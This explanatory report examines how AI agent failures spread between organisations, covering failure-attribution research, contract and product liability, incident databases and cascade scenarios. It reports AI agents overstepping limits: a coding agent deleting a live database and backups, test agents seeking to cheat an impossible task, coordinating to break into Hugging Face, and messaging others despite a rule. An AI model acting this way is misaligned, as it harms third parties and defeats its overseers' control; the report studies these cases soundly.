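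The argument returned in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about that trend. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Nolan also describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, whose coding agent erased a live website and its database after a set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev accepted much of the blame because he had let the agent make changes from start to finish without checks.

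### Finding the faulty step in a log

Researchers have tried to automate this kind of investigation for groups of agents that fail at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 184 failures from 127 such groups. In each log, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as in AgentForesight as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. They spent about 84 hours on this and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

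This is a but-for test with a tie-break. In the factory example, the tie-break would select the freight agent simply because it acted first.

GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step in only 14.2% of cases, even with the better method of judging one step at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same benchmark, and they named the right agent in 57% to 82% of logs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to find the faulty step from a language model's internal activity. The table shows how often each method found the right step. The test sets differ slightly, so small gaps mean little.

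| Method | Short logs (about 9 steps) | Long logs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 20% | 8% |
| Five recent commercial models | 43–52% | 25–39% |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% |

ReCast reached 91.4% on another benchmark, Who&When Pro, but it had trained on other examples from the same collection. The benchmark's test cases were also easier, since a random guess was right 26% of the time. The lower figures probably better indicate how ReCast would do on a company's unfamiliar logs.

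Some apparent mistakes in identifying the failing step may be defensible answers. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about which step failed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts their decision to write code and blames a later step. The paper therefore argues that a benchmark should accept several causes, each with its reasons.

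### Re-running the failure

A log doesn't show what would have happened if something had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. To tell them apart, investigators should restore the system to an earlier state, change one thing and let the agent continue.

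Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied 62 failures in a simulated back office where agents issued refunds, handled recalls and corrected stock records. A model read each failed run and chose one action to replace. The original agent then continued from that point five times. To allow for lucky recoveries, the researchers also let the agent continue five times from its original action. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over this comparison, though its lead over the other models could be due to chance. Five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

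One failed run could be repaired in at least two ways. Rewriting an email to a customer at step 43 usually led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five without the change. Looking up a particular order at step 34 led to success in three of five, compared with none without the lookup. An investigator who had to name a single cause would have left one of these out. Across all the failures, the models that agreed most with the others about the decisive step were not reliably the best at repairing it.

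Re-running works only if the restored copy behaves like the original. In a test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, copies with identical records behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies did not include the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. The copies all behaved the same way, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the problem. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference.

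Such re-runs, like the digital copies discussed earlier, cover only the systems a company controls. The supplier could re-run its freight agent with a Monday delivery, but it couldn't restore the warehouse's queue or the factory's stock. These studies also start from a task that failed, whereas the freight agent's task succeeded.

### Foreseeable loss and a late mill shaft

Contracts decide many of these disputes, whatever investigators find. The law generally holds a company to the commitments its automated systems make, even if no employee reviewed them. The supplier in the example promised delivery by Tuesday but delivered on Thursday. It can't escape liability by pointing out that its agent chose the date, although this doesn't settle how much it owes.

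The leading case on that question, *Hadley v. Baxendale* (Court of Exchequer, 1854), was about a late delivery. The crankshaft of a mill in Gloucester broke, and the millers paid a carrier to take it to Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. The carrier's neglect delayed it, so the mill was idle for several extra days. The millers claimed their lost profits and a jury awarded them damages, but the court ordered a new trial.

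The court allowed damages for losses that arise naturally from the breach and for losses that both parties could reasonably have had in mind, when they made the contract, as the probable result of a breach. It reasoned that most millers who sent off a broken shaft would not lose profits from a delay, because they might have a spare. The carrier would have been liable for the lost profits if it had known of the special circumstances. According to the case report, the millers' servant told the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the judgment treats this as never communicated.

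The factory is in the same position as the millers. It can recover the $12,000 only if stopped lines are an ordinary result of late parts, or if the supplier knew how little stock the factory held when the two signed the contract. This gives the factory a reason to disclose its weak points. The supplier can then charge more or take more care. The court thought it unjust to deprive a party of that chance to negotiate.

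A warning may make a company liable for a loss without helping its AI agent foresee that loss. The factory might warn a salesperson at the supplier, who files the email where the freight agent can't read it. A court would probably still treat the supplier as informed, but the agent would keep changing dates. Facts that arise after the contract is made, such as a temporary shortage next spring, don't count under the rule, even if the agent can see them when it acts. Companies can avoid these arguments by agreeing on a fixed sum in advance, as the trucking firm did for missed loads in the freight example.

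### Waivers and caps

Many contracts remove the protection a customer would get from disclosing its circumstances. Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, warns that standard contracts with AI vendors exclude consequential damages, which are roughly the losses that follow from a customer's particular circumstances and not from the breach alone. The guide lists excess stock, express freight, downtime and lost production as the losses agents are most likely to cause, and says such a waiver may bar recovery of them. If the factory's contract has a similar waiver, telling the supplier about its low stock may not help the factory, because a loss that is recoverable only through such a warning is typically consequential.

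Vendors also commonly limit their liability to the fees paid, often a year's subscription. Suppose the supplier pays $30,000 a year for its agent, and a fault in the agent leads to ten stoppages that cost the supplier $120,000. Even without a waiver, the supplier would bear at least $90,000. It would also have to show that the fault lay with the vendor. Foley & Lardner point out that the cause may lie in the model, the data, the configuration or the lack of oversight. This can involve the vendor, the company's own IT staff, a data provider and the installer. They advise manufacturers to negotiate higher caps, exceptions to waivers and access to the records of an agent's decisions.

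### What the EU's new directive covers

Product liability law lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without having a contract or proving negligence. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this to software and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and covers damage to natural persons but not companies.

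The directive's recitals state that pure economic loss does not by itself trigger liability, though claims under other laws remain possible. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A patient could therefore claim under the directive if a defective agent's rerouting spoiled a medicine and made them ill, but the factory could not claim for its stopped line, nor a warehouse for its overtime.

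A claimant must also show that the product was defective. That may be hard if the agent did what a reasonable user would expect and the harm came from rules at other companies.

### Who has a reason to prevent distant effects

Without a warning to the supplier, the factory bears its own $12,000 loss, so it has a good reason to spend $2,500 a year on extra stock. The warehouse could prevent the same loss for $600 by adding an alert, but it probably owes nothing, because it has no contract with the factory and never promised anyone a Tuesday slot. The law therefore gives the factory a reason to act, even though its precaution costs about four times as much as the warehouse's. The factory could pay the warehouse to add the alert, and both would gain, but the factory would first have to find out that the rule exists.

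Liability works better if the factory has disclosed its low stock and the contract contains no waiver. The supplier, which already deals with both other companies, then bears the loss. It would ask the warehouse for the $600 alert rather than forbid date changes, which would cost it $20,000. A waiver removes that incentive from the only company that could easily have arranged the cheapest solution.

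None of this helps much when a loss is spread across many firms. If forty firms each lose $300 and tracing the cause costs $1,000, no single firm has a reason to investigate, although together they have lost $12,000. The company whose agent started the chain may never learn of the losses.

Companies sometimes prevent harm without legal pressure. Amazon added peer review after the Cost Explorer interruption even though, by its own account, no customer had asked about it. But Amazon could see that its own service had failed, while the supplier's records would show only that a part arrived two days late and that $400 was saved.

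## How large such cascades have been and could become

If an agent's decision delays a part and nobody traces the delay to the agent, nobody files an incident report. Public records therefore probably miss most losses of this kind and mainly cover sudden, visible damage such as deleted databases. They show how harm can reach other companies, but not how often it does.

### Counting agent incidents

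The AI Incident Database is deliberately broad, with examples of incidents ranging from a fatal autonomous car crash to a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system, and explain that the database doesn't judge every factual claim. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Some were recent, while others came from older reporting, including a large group from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026). A jump in the total may therefore reflect what the editors were working on.

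Other researchers have built narrower collections. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security vendor Cyera, gathered 7,246 records from incident databases, research, the security press and online forums for *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026). They sorted the records with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. Kumar, HN and colleagues, whose employer also sells agent security, searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) and required a supporting quotation for every entry. Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI agents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) to search for reports and check each one against the most detailed source available.

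| Collection | Period covered | Incidents kept | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | September 2023 to May 2026 | 344 | 188 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2022 to early September 2026 | 487 | 87 |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2025 to October 2026 | 199 | 62 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the rules for inclusion. Cyera's cases include a user's complaint that a coding agent moved about 1,446 units of a digital currency between two of the user's own accounts. They also include customer records that Sears Home Services left in a publicly accessible database, which could have happened without an agent. Cyera's category counts add up to 218, so some cases presumably count twice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses a different definition and finds far more cases. It starts from 3,754 records in two public databases and keeps 695 as failures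 between people and agents.

When Wang and colleagues checked their 253 original entries against the sources, they corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted. One of the two concerned a finished season of a Swedish television show. According to a headline, an AI agent had deleted it, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

None of the three collections gives a count of incidents that spread from one organisation to another. The closest figure is Cyera's 30 cases of "service and physical disruption", which include cloud outages, robotaxis that froze with passengers inside, and the disputed Kiro interruption at Amazon. Kumar and colleagues couldn't analyse financial losses or whether anyone could undo the damage, because sources too rarely report either. Wang and colleagues' ten settings don't include logistics or pricing, so their catalogue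 doesn't show how often anything like the freight example happens.

Reported cases are increasing. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents in 2025 that met their criteria and involved no attacker, and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. But companies also used more agents in 2026, and nobody knows how many ran without trouble. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating such counts as failure rates. In their main sample, real harm occurred in 24% of the records, or 40% when they left out the ten websites that supplied the most records.

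Under-reporting, on the other hand, makes the counts too low. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) points out that incident databases built on news articles cover only what companies, courts, regulators or journalists make public. Halamish and Tokarev add that companies may keep quiet about small or quickly repaired damage, or never notice it.

Company surveys suggest that trouble with agents is far more common. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 business decision-makers and found that 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident involving an agent. Claw Times reports that 65% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey had a cybersecurity incident caused by agents over twelve months. Cawley (2026) reports that just over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue.

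If each of the 800 respondents came from a different organisation, 98% would mean at least 784 incidents, more than any of the three collections contains. Either the collections miss many incidents or the survey counts minor trouble as disruption, and probably both are true. The companies that supported the first two surveys, Rubrik and Token Security, also sell protection against such trouble. The surveys provide little information about how far incidents spread. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 31% reported service delays, but that figure combines delays for customers with delays inside the company.

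### Damage that reached other organisations in 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026, a coding agent working in its test environment had a credential problem. According to Halamish and Tokarev, the agent then sent the live system a deletion command that erased the database and its backups in nine seconds. Rental companies lost access to reservations, payments and customer records.

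Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Halamish and Tokarev report that recovery took more than two days, relied partly on a three-month-old backup and left some data permanently lost. Wicho's *Cruce de cables* (2026) describes the loss as temporary. Deleting live data to solve a problem in a test environment was careless rather than locally sensible. The harm reached many companies at once because they all depended on the same database.

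The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved far more interaction between agents. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the published investigations, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated environments in July 2026. Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and discovered the other agents through a shared software repository. One opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they reached internal datasets and credentials.

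Asking for help was a sensible way to do the assigned work, but the break-in that followed was not. Wang and colleagues recreated the request for help with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted a request on it. None of the 70 posted when the same line listed a read-only file server instead. In a later run, 39 of 50 agents without a key messaged other workers despite an explicit rule against it. No agent passed a key to another in these tests, and the researchers did not recreate the attack.

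One of the November 2026 outages was closer to a sensible decision with side effects, although people made the final changes. AI tools had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install fixes. On November 17, an internal network at the US National Security Agency went down. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed these fixes, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected.

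Repairing a known flaw is sensible, but the repair can affect systems its installers haven't checked. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), the software executive Amit Shah says that the person who approves a repair sees a recommendation but not the systems it touches. Forlini also reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked failed repairs to outages at banks, and that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that an AI model had exposed. But JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its outage, Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its email outage that month, and the government saw no sign that the outages were connected.

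Bloor Research repeats an account of an agent that shut down a server to deal with an emerging fault, which also took down critical services that were unrelated to the fault but ran on the same server. Of these cases, this one best fits the definition of a locally sensible decision, but the account is second-hand and Bloor Research doesn't name the company. Bloor Research also argues that the problem is older than AI, and recalls a bank that gave a new system's jobs priority over everything else, including the database changes the system needed, which stopped the whole project.

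### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The US flash crash of 2010 is the best-studied example of automated decisions combining quickly, though the programs used fixed rules, not language models. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators could study it in much more detail than the other cases here. Staff of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

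Share prices had already fallen that day amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This rule made sense only if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers.

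High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then tried to resell them. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, so the selling program sped up. If traders passed the same contracts around until the volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 a minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 2,700, even though no new buyers had arrived.

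The E-mini price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Trading in individual shares was disrupted for longer, because many firms' programs had stopped trading when prices moved too far. With few orders left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at extreme prices.

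The $1 trillion or so that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives as the cost of the crash is better understood as a temporary fall in market value, since most of it returned within minutes. Investors who sold at the bottom did lose money, unless their trades were cancelled.

The regulators' report described the large sell order as a main cause of the crash. CME Group, which owns the exchange, objected that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the seller sold more than half of its contracts after prices had begun to recover. In 2015, US prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders meant to mislead other traders. Sarao later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but he had also placed them on many other days without a crash. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading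 records and concluded in 2017 that high-frequency traders didn't start the fall but made it worse.

These explanations can all be partly right if the crash needed a large seller, a nervous market and fast traders at the same time. Whether the sell order was locally sensible is also debatable, because the same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a method that accounted for price and time as well as volume.

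### A fictional collapse in 2028

The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes a much worse hypothetical cascade. In July 2028, a minor bug disables a major internet provider. Its customers' agents automatically rent servers from other cloud companies, whose agents mistake the rush for an attack and lock out new customers. Companies with their own servers switch to them, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Autonomous cars stop in the road and block ambulances. Millions of small investors' agents try to profit from the turmoil. Hundreds of people die before the authorities restore order, partly by closing all markets.

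The essay presents this as fiction and predicts that experts will dispute the details. The electricity step looks weak, because when work moves from one server to another, much of its power use moves with it instead of adding to the total. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a more technical scenario in which agents trade electricity in a smart grid and copy one another until prices become unstable. They call a risk systemic if it could harm a large part of society. Their scenarios are also invented, so they show how such harm could happen but not how likely it is.

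The general argument that a cascade could become a catastrophe combines five claims. Agents will become common in essential services. They will react alike because they share models, data and providers. They will act too fast for people to step in. Companies will have removed slack to save money. Nobody will be able to stop the whole system.

The evidence is strongest for rapid adoption. Quinn's *1.5 Million Enterprise AI Agents At Risk of 'Going Rogue'* reports an estimate by the software company Gravitee that businesses already run about three million agents, half of them without security oversight. But the potential harm also depends on what the agents do, and one that only sorts emails can't cause a blackout. Reid and colleagues mostly found agents in narrow roles, and official guidance still recommends using them only for low-risk tasks. This caution may not last, since 90% of those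 surveyed by Economist Enterprise said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate them.

Some evidence also suggests that agents react alike. Wang and colleagues recreated an incident in which an agent entered a restricted part of an Australian health portal. Five models from four companies made the same mistake in 14 of 15 runs. The herding experiments and the AWS outage of October 2025 point to similar risks from shared information and shared providers. But models also differ. In recreated incidents where an agent had ignored an explicit rule, OpenAI's two models never repeated the harm, while the other three did so in 23% to 30% of runs. The fictional cascade doesn't depend entirely on similarity either, because the agents at cloud companies, utilities and trading platforms have different jobs and harm one another by doing them.

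### Speed, spare capacity and the power to stop

Erasing the PocketOS database took nine seconds, and the worst of the flash crash took only minutes. No person could have reviewed those decisions in time. But an automatic safeguard can be just as fast, as the five-second trading pause was. Many reactions outside software are slow. The freight cascade took months, so people had time to intervene but didn't know that they should.

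Companies can lose slack by cutting it directly. David Woods, an expert on complex systems at Ohio State University, says in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) that "we're cutting out the cross checks, we're cutting out the tests". Companies can also lose slack by unknowingly relying on the same slack as others. Suppose that 100 companies each plan to move to a second cloud provider if their first one fails, and that the second has room for 20. Every plan works when a company tests it alone, but if the first provider fails for everyone, 80 companies have no backup. Agents that carry out these plans within seconds would fill the spare room before anyone could decide which hospitals or banks needed it most.

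Companies have a reason to restore spare capacity after a costly failure, but that reason is weaker when the shortage is shared and appears only in an emergency. Cloud providers could sell reserved emergency capacity, but each customer would have to pay for something it hopes never to use.

The best evidence for the last claim comes from SIPRI, which points out that developers mostly test their own agents, that no framework requires or enables them to test how agents from different companies interact, and that unwanted behaviour may be much harder to contain across many systems. In several essential services, however, someone has the authority to stop everything. After a network failure on November 13, 2026, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration held planes on the ground nationwide for more than four hours. The disruption was severe, but such a stop keeps planes out of the air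 while controllers lack a working network.

A cascade can also end without a complete stop. In the chain model described earlier, if each event sets off 1.1 others on average, blocking three reactions in ten lowers the figure to 0.77, and the chain dies out. A few well-placed operators might therefore be able to end a cascade. They would need to recognise it early and take emergency measures that don't set off new reactions, unlike the cloud companies' lock-outs in the fictional case.

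If each of the five claims has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 17%. Without the claim about similar reactions, which a catastrophe may not need, the figure is 24%. But the claims aren't independent, because the same pressure to cut costs encourages companies to adopt agents and remove slack. Neither figure is a forecast of catastrophe, because even if all the claims were true, an event would still have to start one.

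### Reasons to expect containment

Within weeks of the flash crash, US exchanges began to introduce automatic pauses in trading for individual shares, and they later added limits on how far a price could move. No comparable crash has since spread across the whole US stock market. However, on August 24, 2015, the safeguards halted trading more than 1,200 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the affected shares.

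Newer models also repeat fewer known mistakes. Wang and colleagues compared six models on 63 recreated incidents. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newest, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the others. Some reported mistakes, including a $441,000 transfer from a digital wallet, recurred only with older or weaker models. When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the five models in the main study caused no harm. However, that user approved only what the task required and was not subject to fatigue.

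Most failures still end within one organisation or one service. Even the outages of November 2026 were less unusual than they seemed. Walker reports that the monitoring service Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in one week, the most in a year. Yet the previous 30 days had only three major outages, where five is typical. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, a decades-old problem, and had nothing to do with AI-written code. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the wave of rushed repairs should peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying flaws.

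This record is less reassuring about rare, large failures than about ordinary ones. In the chain model, a system can move much closer to its threshold with almost no change in the share of chains that end immediately. Similarly, the market had absorbed large sell orders many times before the flash crash.

Agents may dampen disturbances as well as spread them. In the typhoon experiment, agents' orders varied less than customer demand in normal weather, although the storm warning then raised their costs. Some engineers want agents to respond first to software failures, because an agent watching a server can act on a small fault at night before an engineer wakes up.

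In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects AI agents to repair faults successfully in many cases. To do this without waiting for people, the agents need permission to change live systems. But Hochstein argues that they will one day face a fault too complex for them, try to repair it anyway and make it worse. Engineers will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents keep making changes. Better models may not solve this, because their behaviour could become more complex without becoming more human-like.

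Hochstein bases his prediction on experience rather than measurement, mainly on the fact that complex control systems have contributed to some of the worst failures elsewhere, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. An agent could reduce the danger by calling an engineer early, as supporters of the idea propose, but before making any harmful change it would have to recognise that it could not fix the fault itself.

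Suppose a company has 50 outages a year that last two hours each, 100 hours in total. Agents repair 49 of them in ten minutes each, which takes about eight hours altogether, but they make the other one worse. The company has less downtime over the year unless that outage lasts more than about 92 hours. A trial of a few months would probably include only the ten-minute repairs.
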